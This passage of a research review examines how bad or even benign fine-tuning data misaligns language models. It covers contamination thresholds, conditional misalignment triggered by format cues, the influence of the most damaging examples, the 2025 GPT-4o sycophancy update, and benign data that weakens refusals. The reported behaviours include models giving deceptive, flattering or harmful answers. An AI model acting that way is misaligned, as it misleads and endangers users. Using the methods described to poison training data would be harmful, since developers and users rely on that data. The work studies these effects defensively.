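| Wrong financial advice | Correct financial advice | Answers rated "evil" | 75% |
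| Incorrect code | Correct code | Answers rated "evil" | None up to 90% |
| Wrong medical advice | General instructions | Honesty under pressure | 1% |
| Insecure code | Ordinary chat | The eight standard questions | None up to 90% |
| Insecure code | Ordinary chat | The same questions in a coding format | 5% |

The OpenAI team used a stricter grader than Betley's, which can only raise the threshold. Their grader counted malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not views such as a wish for more power. The team also warn that 25% is not a safe limit, because earlier poisoning research changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares. The wrong answers they used were synthetic, and they found weaker effects with human-written data.

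The researchers found the 5% figure by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to one theme. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. When 5% of the training data was bad, in either code or health, this feature was already substantially more active, although the share of misaligned answers was still zero. A developer could use the feature as an early warning, but a more active feature isn't itself a harm, and someone would have to decide how large a rise is too much.

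Ouyang and colleagues place the turning point at about 50% correct data. Their paper describes the effect of only 10–25% incorrect data in three different ways. According to the abstract, the model's skill falls dramatically but its moral alignment does not. The results section reports insignificant effects on both, and the conclusion reports a dramatic drop in both. The conclusion's stronger claim serves the interests of Invisible Technologies, the data company that employs two of the three authors.

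The team's detailed figures best match their results section. Graders' scores put 3% of coding answers in the poor or dangerous categories when 10% of the training code was incorrect, and 5% when 25% was incorrect, compared with 4% for GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. In finance, no answers were poor or dangerous at either level of incorrect data, but the share rated "excellent" fell from 89% to 16% with 10% obviously wrong advice. The team had no model fine-tuned on entirely correct data and used the original GPT-4o as their "100% correct" point, so fine-tuning itself may have caused this drop.

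On moral alignment, the finance models gave no "evil" answers until more than half of the data was wrong. At 75% wrong, the rate was 5.0% for subtle errors and 9.5% for obvious ones. At 90%, the rates were 38.9% and 22.5%. The coding models gave no "evil" answers at any proportion of bad data, whereas OpenAI's team saw mild misalignment at 75% insecure code. The kind of bad code or the sampling may explain the difference. Ouyang's team tested at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next word, so bad behaviour that occurs in 5% of randomly sampled answers might never appear.

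The lowest threshold comes from a test of honesty. Hu's team used MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. When 1% of the training data was wrong medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% from its original value, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 8%.

On a second test, DeceptionBench, Hu and colleagues conclude that Qwen shows clear misalignment at 2% bad data and Llama only at about 30%. Llama's deception rates don't support a threshold that precise:

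| Wrong medical advice | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate | 25.7% | 21.1% | 26.0% | 23.5% | 30.6% | 26.7% |

These percentages are based on about 180 scored answers per model, so the rise at 30% is about nine extra deceptive answers. At 50%, the rate is almost back to where it started.

### A score of zero on one test

A model can do well on the standard questions and still have changed a lot. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. For each behaviour they computed

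(r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers showing the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 34.4%, for example, gives 0.18, because the rate has covered 18% of the distance to its maximum.

Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the standard questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on one set of wrong maths answers also gave a score of 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. The standard score is still informative, since it had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across behaviours. But of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models the team found with identical standard scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

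The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of test. On the same datasets, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both figures are imperfect measures of susceptibility. The team trained small added matrices instead of the full models, and in Qwen3.8 these did not modify an important part of most layers. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence.

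The same share of bad examples can produce different misalignment rates, even when the model, the test and the starting data are fixed. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

Superficial features of the data, such as answer length, can also affect the results. Rao's team trained their model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 good examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. The length difference explained the apparent cure but not the original misalignment, which the team reproduced. They conclude, from one model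 and mainly one dataset, that such effects are real but brittle.

The percentage of bad data also depends on whether researchers count examples or text. If good answers are three times as long as bad ones, a set with equal numbers of each contains only 25% bad text. Training usually adjusts the model on every word of an answer, so the share of text may matter more than the share of examples. Two teams could therefore both report "50% bad data" after training on quite different amounts of bad text.

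A threshold therefore depends on the combination of model, data, training procedure and test, just as a threshold breakdown point depends on the size of change someone chooses.

### Conditional misalignment

The biggest gap between two measurements comes from asking the same questions in a different format. Dubiński's team mixed Betley's insecure code with helpful chat answers. They asked the eight standard questions both without special instructions and with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that told the model to fill in a template and answer as a Python string. The original model gave no misaligned answers in the Python-string format.

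| Model | Standard format, mixes up to 90% insecure code | Coding format, 20% insecure code | Coding format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o's threshold for a rise of ten percentage points is above 90% in the standard format and no higher than 20% in the coding format. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the bad training data. The bad behaviour is still broad, because questions about gender roles or making money get harmful answers even though their only link to the training data is the Python format.

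They built a second dataset to test whether the same thing happens when good and bad examples look alike. It contained recipes for fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient or dangerous step, and safe recipes for everything else. The harmful recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. They then asked each standard question in its usual form and in a version about fish or the sea.

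At 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions. Its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, matched the original model's. GPT-4.1 separated these contexts from ordinary ones less clearly and gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even at 10%.

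The average rate in the coding format rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions, including one that offered to grant the model a single wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The team trained six models at each of three mixes to check this, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. Such questions may have no single threshold, because a harmful share can lie between two less harmful ones.

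Further training on good data mostly hid the problem rather than removing it. Dubiński's team took models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 helpful chat examples. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard format. In the coding format, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

Someone who planted harmful data would know which cues to test. When harmful examples arrive by accident, the developer may not know that they share a format or subject, so a test on general questions could easily miss their effect.

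### How a small overall rate can hide a large local one

These results suggest that a model's behaviour on an input depends mainly on training examples of the same kind. If so, the relevant quantity is the local contamination rate, which is the fraction of training examples for one kind of input that are bad.

Suppose that a fraction ε of the training examples is bad. Let q be the share of the bad examples that fall on the chosen kind of input, and let p be the share of the clean examples that do. Then a fraction εq of the whole dataset is bad and of this kind, and a fraction (1−ε)p is clean and of this kind. The local contamination rate is

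εq / (εq + (1−ε)p)

This formula is an inference from Huber's mixture, offered to explain the experiments. None of the papers derives it or tests it directly.

In a dataset of 10,000 examples where ε = 1% and, for dangerous requests, q = 1 and p = 0.1%, all 100 bad examples are harmful answers to dangerous requests, and only about ten of the 9,900 clean ones are refusals of such requests. The local rate for dangerous requests is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.00099), or 91%. A guarantee that tolerated any contamination below one half would cover the dataset as a whole but not the dangerous requests.

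The local rate depends on the ratio q/p, which is how much more common the kind of input is in the bad data than in the clean data. The table gives this rate for several values of q/p.

| Overall rate ε | q/p = 1 | q/p = 10 | q/p = 100 | q/p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |

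Large ratios are realistic for chat logs, since Vicuna's conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were almost clean overall but apparently mostly harmful on dangerous requests.

Adding unrelated clean data doesn't change the local rate. If the developer adds 90,000 maths problems to the 10,000 examples, ε falls from 1% to 0.1%, but p falls by about the same factor and the local rate stays at 91%. Adding 100 refusals instead lowers the local rate to 48%, although ε hardly changes. This would help explain why, when the ordinary data contained few refusals, the number of harmful examples predicted the damage better than their share did.

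The formula also distinguishes between mixtures with the same overall percentage of bad data. OpenAI's team diluted insecure code with secure code, so the local rate on coding requests equaled the overall rate. Dubiński's team diluted it with chat, which kept the local rate close to 100% on coding requests and close to zero on chat at every mix. The standard questions resemble chat, and GPT-4o answered them well even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. The same questions resemble the bad data when they are put into a coding template.

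### Does the local rate explain the results?

If the explanation is right, clean examples should help much more when they are of the affected kind. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found this pattern in four models. They trained the models on 1,000 answers that rightly encouraged people to keep or share research data, and the models became more willing to give bad advice about users' private data. Adding as few as 50 good answers about privacy returned misalignment to its level before this training, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help. The result supports the idea that clean data works locally, but it doesn't support the formula itself, because no training example was harmful and the local contamination rate was therefore zero throughout.

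Two findings count against the formula. In Dubiński's recipe experiment, every fish recipe was poisoned in every mix, so the local rate on fish was always 100%. Yet misalignment on sea-themed questions rose as the share of poisoned recipes grew from 10% to 30%. Similarly, GPT-4.1's misalignment rate in the coding format rose from 31.2% to 43.3% between the 20% and 90% mixes. The local rate alone can't explain these rises, but the number of bad examples could, since it normally grows with their share.

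The same share of bad examples within a field can also have different effects depending on the field. OpenAI's team mixed bad health advice with good health advice, and bad code with good code. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples in one case and 75% in the other. The formula counts bad examples but doesn't account for how bad they are or what else they might teach the model.

A more basic difficulty is that emergent misalignment affects inputs that the bad data doesn't cover. Betley's model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of general questions after training only on insecure code. Its fine-tuning data contained no general questions, with good or bad answers, so the local rate of bad examples is undefined (zero divided by zero). In Hu's experiment, a little wrong medical advice reduced honesty in situations unrelated to medicine. Locality still matters, since the misalignment rate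 in Betley's model rose to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding data. Bad examples evidently have some effect everywhere and a stronger effect on inputs similar to them.

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether models need clean data to keep bad behaviour within one context. He trained three models only on harmful medical advice, and every request ended with an instruction to answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of general questions that included the instruction, but to at most 1.0% of those without it. Adding an equal amount of good medical advice without the tags made little difference.

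The formula can't account for this, because there were no clean examples to protect the ordinary questions. The models' earlier safety training could plausibly have supplied them, but then p would depend on the model's whole history, which a developer fine-tuning someone else's model can't measure. The separation was also less complete in other fields. Models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers to 6–16% of questions without the instruction.

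Saxena's results also suggest that kinds of input don't have sharp boundaries. When he reworded the tag instruction for one model, the rate fell from 21.8% to about 10–11%, still well above zero. Anyone using the formula has to decide whether a reworded instruction is the same kind of input, and that decision changes q and p.

A prompt's distance from the bad training data might predict harmful answers better than its category does. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 prompts from real chats lay from the centre of that data. They then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers for "evilness". Prompts closer to the bad data tended to get worse answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07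 before fine-tuning.

The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because the team averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. Still, they found further support by changing the format of the training data but not its content. Requests for advice resemble the standard questions more than coding tasks do, and training on content written as code caused, on average, about half as much misalignment on those questions as training on the same content written as advice.

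A version of the local rate that used distance would give every training example a weight k(x, xᵢ), which is larger the more closely example xᵢ resembles the input x:

local rate at x = Σ_bad k(x, xᵢ) / Σ_all k(x, xᵢ)

This formula is also an inference, and choosing k would be difficult. It removes the need for sharp categories, and the original formula is the special case where k is 1 for examples of the same kind and 0 for all others. But the local rate is still a ratio, so it is 100% at every distance when a dataset has no clean examples. This contradicts both Saxena's and Li's results unless earlier training counts as clean data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on bad data, so their experiments show that nearby bad examples do more damage, but not whether nearby good examples would cancel it.

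## Do natural errors do the same damage as planted ones?

Researchers made most of the bad examples in these experiments on purpose, often by telling a language model to write insecure code or harmful advice. Accidental human errors seem to do less damage than a worst-case adversary could, though sometimes more than random errors at the same rate. Accidental errors are most dangerous when many people make the same one.

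### Wrong answers that people really wrote

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who measured how much bad data it takes to misalign GPT-4o, also fine-tuned it on three sets of flawed human data:

- 6,000 functions from PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable code from public repositories. GPT-4o picked out the most insecure ones and wrote a request to go with each.
- 5,039 poor answers to maths questions.
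- 1,876 questions and answers that were unusable or violated OpenAI's content policy. Some answers, for example, mentioned a graph that the model couldn't see.

For comparison, they trained on secure PrimeVul functions, good maths answers, good general answers and several other sets of ordinary human code and maths.

Some of the fine-tuned models gave many misaligned answers, but those models also gave many incoherent ones. Among the models with few incoherent answers (under 5%, or 15% by a looser definition), misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Synthetic bad advice had misaligned the same model, usually without making it incoherent.

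Bad human data caused only slightly more misalignment than good human data, and not consistently. Even a model trained on harmless Python functions gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8% of the time. To keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested urinating on it every morning. In Huber's terms, raising the contamination rate ε from 0% to 100% made little difference, so a bound that depends on ε would miss most of what went wrong.

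The "toxic persona" feature, which became more active when just 5% of the synthetic data was bad, was not very active in the models trained on human data. The team suspects that these models' problems came from training GPT-4o on text unlike its own. To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in four datasets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes were hard to notice, but training on the rewritten answers produced less incoherence and misalignment.

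They don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data, especially if the data is more clearly malicious. Li and colleagues argue that no general misalignment direction carries over from one misaligned model to another. If they are right, the change could appear in some other feature, so the persona feature's low activity is weaker evidence.

The damage also depends on the starting model. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any fine-tuning. About half of these recommended suicide to people with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning it on benign human data or on examples of cheating at programming tasks raised the rate up to threefold, while the answers stayed coherent. Most of the bad answers were the same kinds as before, so the new data seems to have amplified an existing fault.

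Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for the human-written text most likely to misalign a model. They scored a million web pages by how strongly each activated internal features that can cause misalignment. The top pages included descriptions of villains, accounts of coercion and cynical opinion pieces. They selected up to 1,000 pages for each model, removed web clutter and added a matching user request to each page. They also had GPT-4o mini write new requests and answers based on the same pages.

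| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma 2 9B | Misaligned answers, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 subtly harmful answers written by Claude | 17–28% | 25–35% |
| 1,000 high-scoring web pages, tidied up | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 synthetic pairs based on those pages | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random web pages | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Even the low figures for the tidied web pages overstate their effect, because 73% of the first model's answers and 32% of the second's were incoherent. The content of the pages made some difference, since synthetic pairs based on the high-scoring pages did more damage than those based on random ones. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of a language model's phrasing.

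That uncertainty matters for chat logs because the replies in WildChat are a language model's answers to requests. They may therefore be closer to the synthetic pairs than to the web pages, even though nobody planted them. If human authorship makes accidental errors in web text and public code less dangerous, the same may not be true of harmful replies in chat logs.

### Errors that contradict what the model has learned

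Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowingly Wrong* that some wrong answers do more damage than others because misalignment grows when training makes a model state something that still conflicts with its internal "belief". They measured belief by the probabilities the model gives to multiple-choice options and by a probe, a simple classifier that scores how true a statement is according to the model's internal activity.

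They generated wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, then had the model rewrite each one three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated the results, and the team sorted them into five sets. In one example, the answers to a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower run from Madrid to London to "floating in the Gulf of Mexico".

None of this content was harmful in itself. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest set of wrong maths answers, and to more than 60% after training on the most wrong set. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training, with correlations above 0.8 in magnitude on the standard questions. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned more probability to the correct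 answers in multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the team trained models on false versions of 12 facts about which the original model strongly favoured the truth. They measured how much of that belief survived:

surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average of false ones) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

The team generated two datasets for each fact. For one, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The coherent-world data caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the instructed falsehoods, misalignment on the standard questions rose with surviving belief, with a correlation of 0.96 when the team excluded one outlier, a fact about Pluto.

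If this explanation is right, it has several implications for honest mistakes, although nobody has tested them directly:

- Most honest mistakes are plausible, so they should resemble the mild set and cause little broad misalignment. This is consistent with OpenAI's result for poor maths answers.
- A mistake that the model already shares creates no conflict. It may leave the model wrong about that fact without making it behave badly elsewhere.
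- The same mistakes could do more damage to a better model, because more of them would contradict something it had learned. In Huber's model, neither ε nor Q would have changed.
- A true but surprising update could do the same damage as a false statement. It would count as good data under any contamination model, since it comes from the intended distribution.

These results may not carry over to natural errors, partly because models wrote every answer in these training sets and every answer was wrong. Honest mistakes appear among many correct answers and are usually in people's own words. Wang and colleagues also found a different pattern with harmful advice, with subtly wrong answers misaligning GPT-4o slightly more than cartoonishly wrong ones. Their grader classed absurd replies as incoherent, which may explain part of the difference, but the damage probably doesn't depend on wrongness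 alone.

Filtering would not easily remove falsehoods of this kind. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. The persona vectors tested, which measure traits such as dishonesty in a model's activity, detected that the data was false but did not show which of the two framings would cause more misalignment.

### Average bad data and the worst bad data

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* makes it possible to estimate how much more damage the worst selection of bad examples does than an average one. The researchers, at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then estimated how much each example contributed with

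influence of example m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_m

where φ measures the misaligned behaviour, ℓ_m is the training loss on the example and H is the curvature of the total loss. To check the estimates, they retrained the model without the examples that had the highest or lowest scores, and also on small selections of examples.

| Experiment | Random examples | Most influential examples | Least influential examples |
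|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 20% of the data | about 45% | about 40% | almost 55% |
| Train on only 5% of the data | slightly above 45% | up to 60% | about 20% |

Removing a random fifth of the bad advice had little effect. With only 295 examples, the most damaging selection caused about three times as much misalignment as the mildest and about a third more than the full dataset.

Natural errors are unlikely to produce the most damaging set of examples. A random draw of 295 of the 5,900 examples would include about 15 of the 295 most influential, give or take four. An attacker would also find it hard to choose the most influential examples without access to the target model. Influence scores from other models worked less well on OLMo, and in the career and education datasets some models' scores were negatively correlated.

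The same difficulty affects developers who clean their data. Removing the 20% of examples that the safety classifier WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. WildGuard could separate bad advice from good almost perfectly, but it was worse at ranking the bad advice by how much damage it would do.

These results probably understate the gap between average and worst-case data. The researchers could choose only from bad advice that GPT-4o had already written, while the adversary in strong contamination can insert any text. The training data was also all bad, so the experiment shows how the choice of Q matters but not how much contamination a mostly good dataset could tolerate.

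### Earlier evidence from image classification

Researchers in image classification had compared natural and artificial errors under controlled conditions years earlier. Two of their studies seem to disagree.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built training sets in which between 0% and 80% of the examples were wrong. They either changed the labels of good images at random or replaced good images with incorrect results from Google image searches. Web errors did less damage. When the researchers trained networks from scratch to recognise 196 kinds of car, accuracy averaged 77.7% with web errors and 53.8% with random ones. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, the averages were 64.9% and 58.3%. The difference on Mini-ImageNet almost disappeared when training started from a network that had already learned from clean images.

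However, the web errors were harder to correct. With half of the Mini-ImageNet examples wrong, the team's robust training method improved peak accuracy by 16.3% on random errors but by only 2.4% on web errors.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found that human errors did more damage than synthetic ones. Three paid workers labeled each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The team then created synthetic errors with the same overall error rate and the same confusions between classes, so that trucks were mislabeled as cars equally often in both versions. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the 92.9% that standard training reached with clean labels. The synthetic figures are calculated from the accuracies and gaps that the team reported.

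| Labels used | Share wrong | Loss with synthetic errors | Loss with human errors | Worst case for a majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 0.8 points | 5.2 points | 18 points |
| One worker's label | 17.2% | 1.9 points | 7.9 points | 34 points |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 6.2 points | 15.2 points | 80 points |

The last column is calculated for an idealised learner that gives each image the most common label among similar training images. An adversary has to corrupt about half of the labels in a group of similar images to change the learner's answer for that group. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of all labels can therefore change the answers for groups containing a fraction of about 2ε of all the images.

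In this comparison, human errors reduced accuracy about two to six times as much as synthetic errors at the same rate, but only about 20% to 30% as much as the worst case. The errors in the 40.2% set are less natural than the others because the team deliberately kept the wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, human errors reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points more than synthetic ones. Divide-Mix, a robust training method, nearly eliminated this difference on CIFAR-10.

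The two studies may have reached different results because their errors affected different kinds of images. Many of the wrong web images showed things that belonged to none of the classes, so they probably taught the network little about the test images. The random labels in the same study contradicted the correct ones. Wei's workers, by contrast, tended to mislabel ambiguous images, so similar images often received the same wrong label and the network learned it. Whether an error is natural seems to matter less than whether it affects the kinds of inputs used in the test and is consistent with other errors on those inputs.

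### When most people make the same error

The clearest case of ordinary feedback damaging a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so it was more likely to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

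OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It called the later explanation an early assessment. Because the update combined several changes, that explanation doesn't show how much damage the ratings did on their own.

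The people who clicked those buttons were not attacking the model, and each rating could be an accurate record of what someone liked. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an earlier analysis of human preference data found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that this bias passes into the trained model and grows, even when the reward model is trained on unlimited data.

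A small calculation shows how. Suppose that a model is equally likely to give an agreeable answer or a candid one, and that careful raters would prefer the candid answer 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the candid answer's advantage in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Standard reward training then gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(y) / β )

With β at 0.1, the trained model gives the candid answer 98% of the time. If 15% of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier example of refusal labels, that rate falls to 94% when the errors are independent flips. It falls to 12% when every error changes "candid" to "agreeable", which cuts support for the candid answer to 45%.

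*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a more controlled test of optimising a deployed model for what users like. It trained a model partly to attract "Love" reactions and tested each version on at least a million prompts. The version that weighted this reward most heavily received 28% more "Love" reactions than the baseline, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. A version that weighted the reward less received 9.7% more.

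A bias can also begin in one small part of the training data and spread. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other personalities. Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the model's training had started before the company found the cause. A more serious habit could spread in the same way.

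Worst-case bounds therefore overstate the damage from scattered mistakes, by a factor of roughly three to five in the image example. Shared biases, however, can exceed the amount of contamination a guarantee allows for. If they move support for the candid answer from 60% to 45%, the Huber contamination rate is at least 1 − 0.45/0.60 = 25%, even though every rater may have answered sincerely. A guarantee for up to 10% contamination would not apply. A developer who took users' preferences as the intended distribution would measure no contamination.

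An attacker usually controls a small share of the data, while a common human tendency can affect most of it, including the data used for testing. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had responded well.

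## Can a contamination model explain safety loss when no example is harmful?

A developer can at least remove insecure code and flattering replies from a dataset. But fine-tuning also weakens refusal when the data consists of ordinary requests and answers that no reviewer would object to. If nothing in the dataset is bad, the contamination rate ε is zero, and it is unclear how a contamination model could explain the weaker refusal.

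### The early evidence

Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), trained two chat models for one epoch on popular instruction datasets. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that received answers graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on Dolly, another instruction dataset, had a slightly smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the safety loss.

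Six months later, He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. They ranked harmless Alpaca examples by their resemblance to openly harmful ones and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100. The model complied with 71.0% of harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random examples and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. Many of the top 100 were lists or maths questions. The paper calls the chosen examples "seemingly benign but effectively harmful", which suggests defining bad data by its effect.

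### How often harmless data weakens refusal

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless datasets, producing 138 new versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of these versions.

The loss of refusal depended heavily on the type of data. The main experiments covered seven models with three random seeds each. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15, with median rises in compliance of 22, 22 and 15 points. Medical exam questions and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points.

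These results don't give a reliable list of safe datasets. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the same model kept its refusals in Cao's GSM8K runs. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the effect also varied with the languages of the training data and the test. Even with the same model and data, Cao's results typically differed by 5 points across three seeds, and in one case by 26.

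### A few outliers, or almost any example?

A contamination model would fit well if a few unusual examples did nearly all the damage. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for this. It picked 100 harmless outliers from Alpaca and 100 from Dolly, using a statistical measure of how unusual each example was. Before training, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.18 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Training on the outliers raised the score to 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, close to the 3.55 reached by training on 100 openly harmful examples. Training on random examples barely changed the score (1.13 and 1.21).

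The outliers also increased harmfulness when they made up only 1% of a set of about 2,000 Dolly examples, especially with small batches. They reduced the safety of six other models too, and common moderation tools flagged few of the outliers. In Huber's model, P could be the typical examples and Q the outliers, with ε at 1%.

But *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of safety without outliers. Training on random examples did about as much damage as training on those whose gradients conflicted most or least with safety. Some models that had refused almost all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. The team concludes that outliers are sufficient to break safety but not necessary.

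The studies may disagree about random examples because they started with different models. He et al. and Guan et al. mainly used Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained extensively for safety. Guo et al. did their own safety training, and the resulting refusals may have been easier to undo. For such a model, there would be no small fraction of bad examples for a filter to find.

### Bad examples, forgetting or unfamiliar requests?

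Contamination is only one possible explanation of safety loss. A model might instead forget what it learned in safety training, in which case removing examples wouldn't help but rehearsing refusals would. Safety loss could also come from a shift in the input distribution, where the fine-tuning requests differ from the dangerous requests in the test, even though every fine-tuning answer is right.

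Cao's team tested one form of forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases a model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They trained probes on each original model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions that refused less, compared with 87% in the others.

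The models therefore retained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, at least as far as a probe can measure it, but may have stopped acting on it. Guo's experiments support this reading, since starting a model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing any parameters.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model itself had written. Training on the model's own answers damaged safety far less, and with Dolly's questions it slightly improved safety after one epoch. Since the questions were the same, a shift in the requests can't explain the difference. The experiment covered only one small model, but it suggests that the damage comes from learning a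 new way of answering.

### Why removing every bad example can fail

The difficulty for Huber's model has to do with what a robust estimator is supposed to recover.

1. A guarantee under Huber contamination limits how far the trained model can be from the one that the clean distribution P determines.
2. Suppose that P consists of correct solutions to maths problems. The loss is then −E[log π(y|x)], where the average is over maths problems x and their solutions y.
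3. Take two models that solve every problem identically, one of which refuses all dangerous requests while the other complies with all of them. Their losses are exactly equal.
4. P therefore doesn't determine whether the model refuses. That depends on the starting model and on what training does to it along the way.
5. A perfect estimator, which removed every trace of Q, would leave this question just as open.

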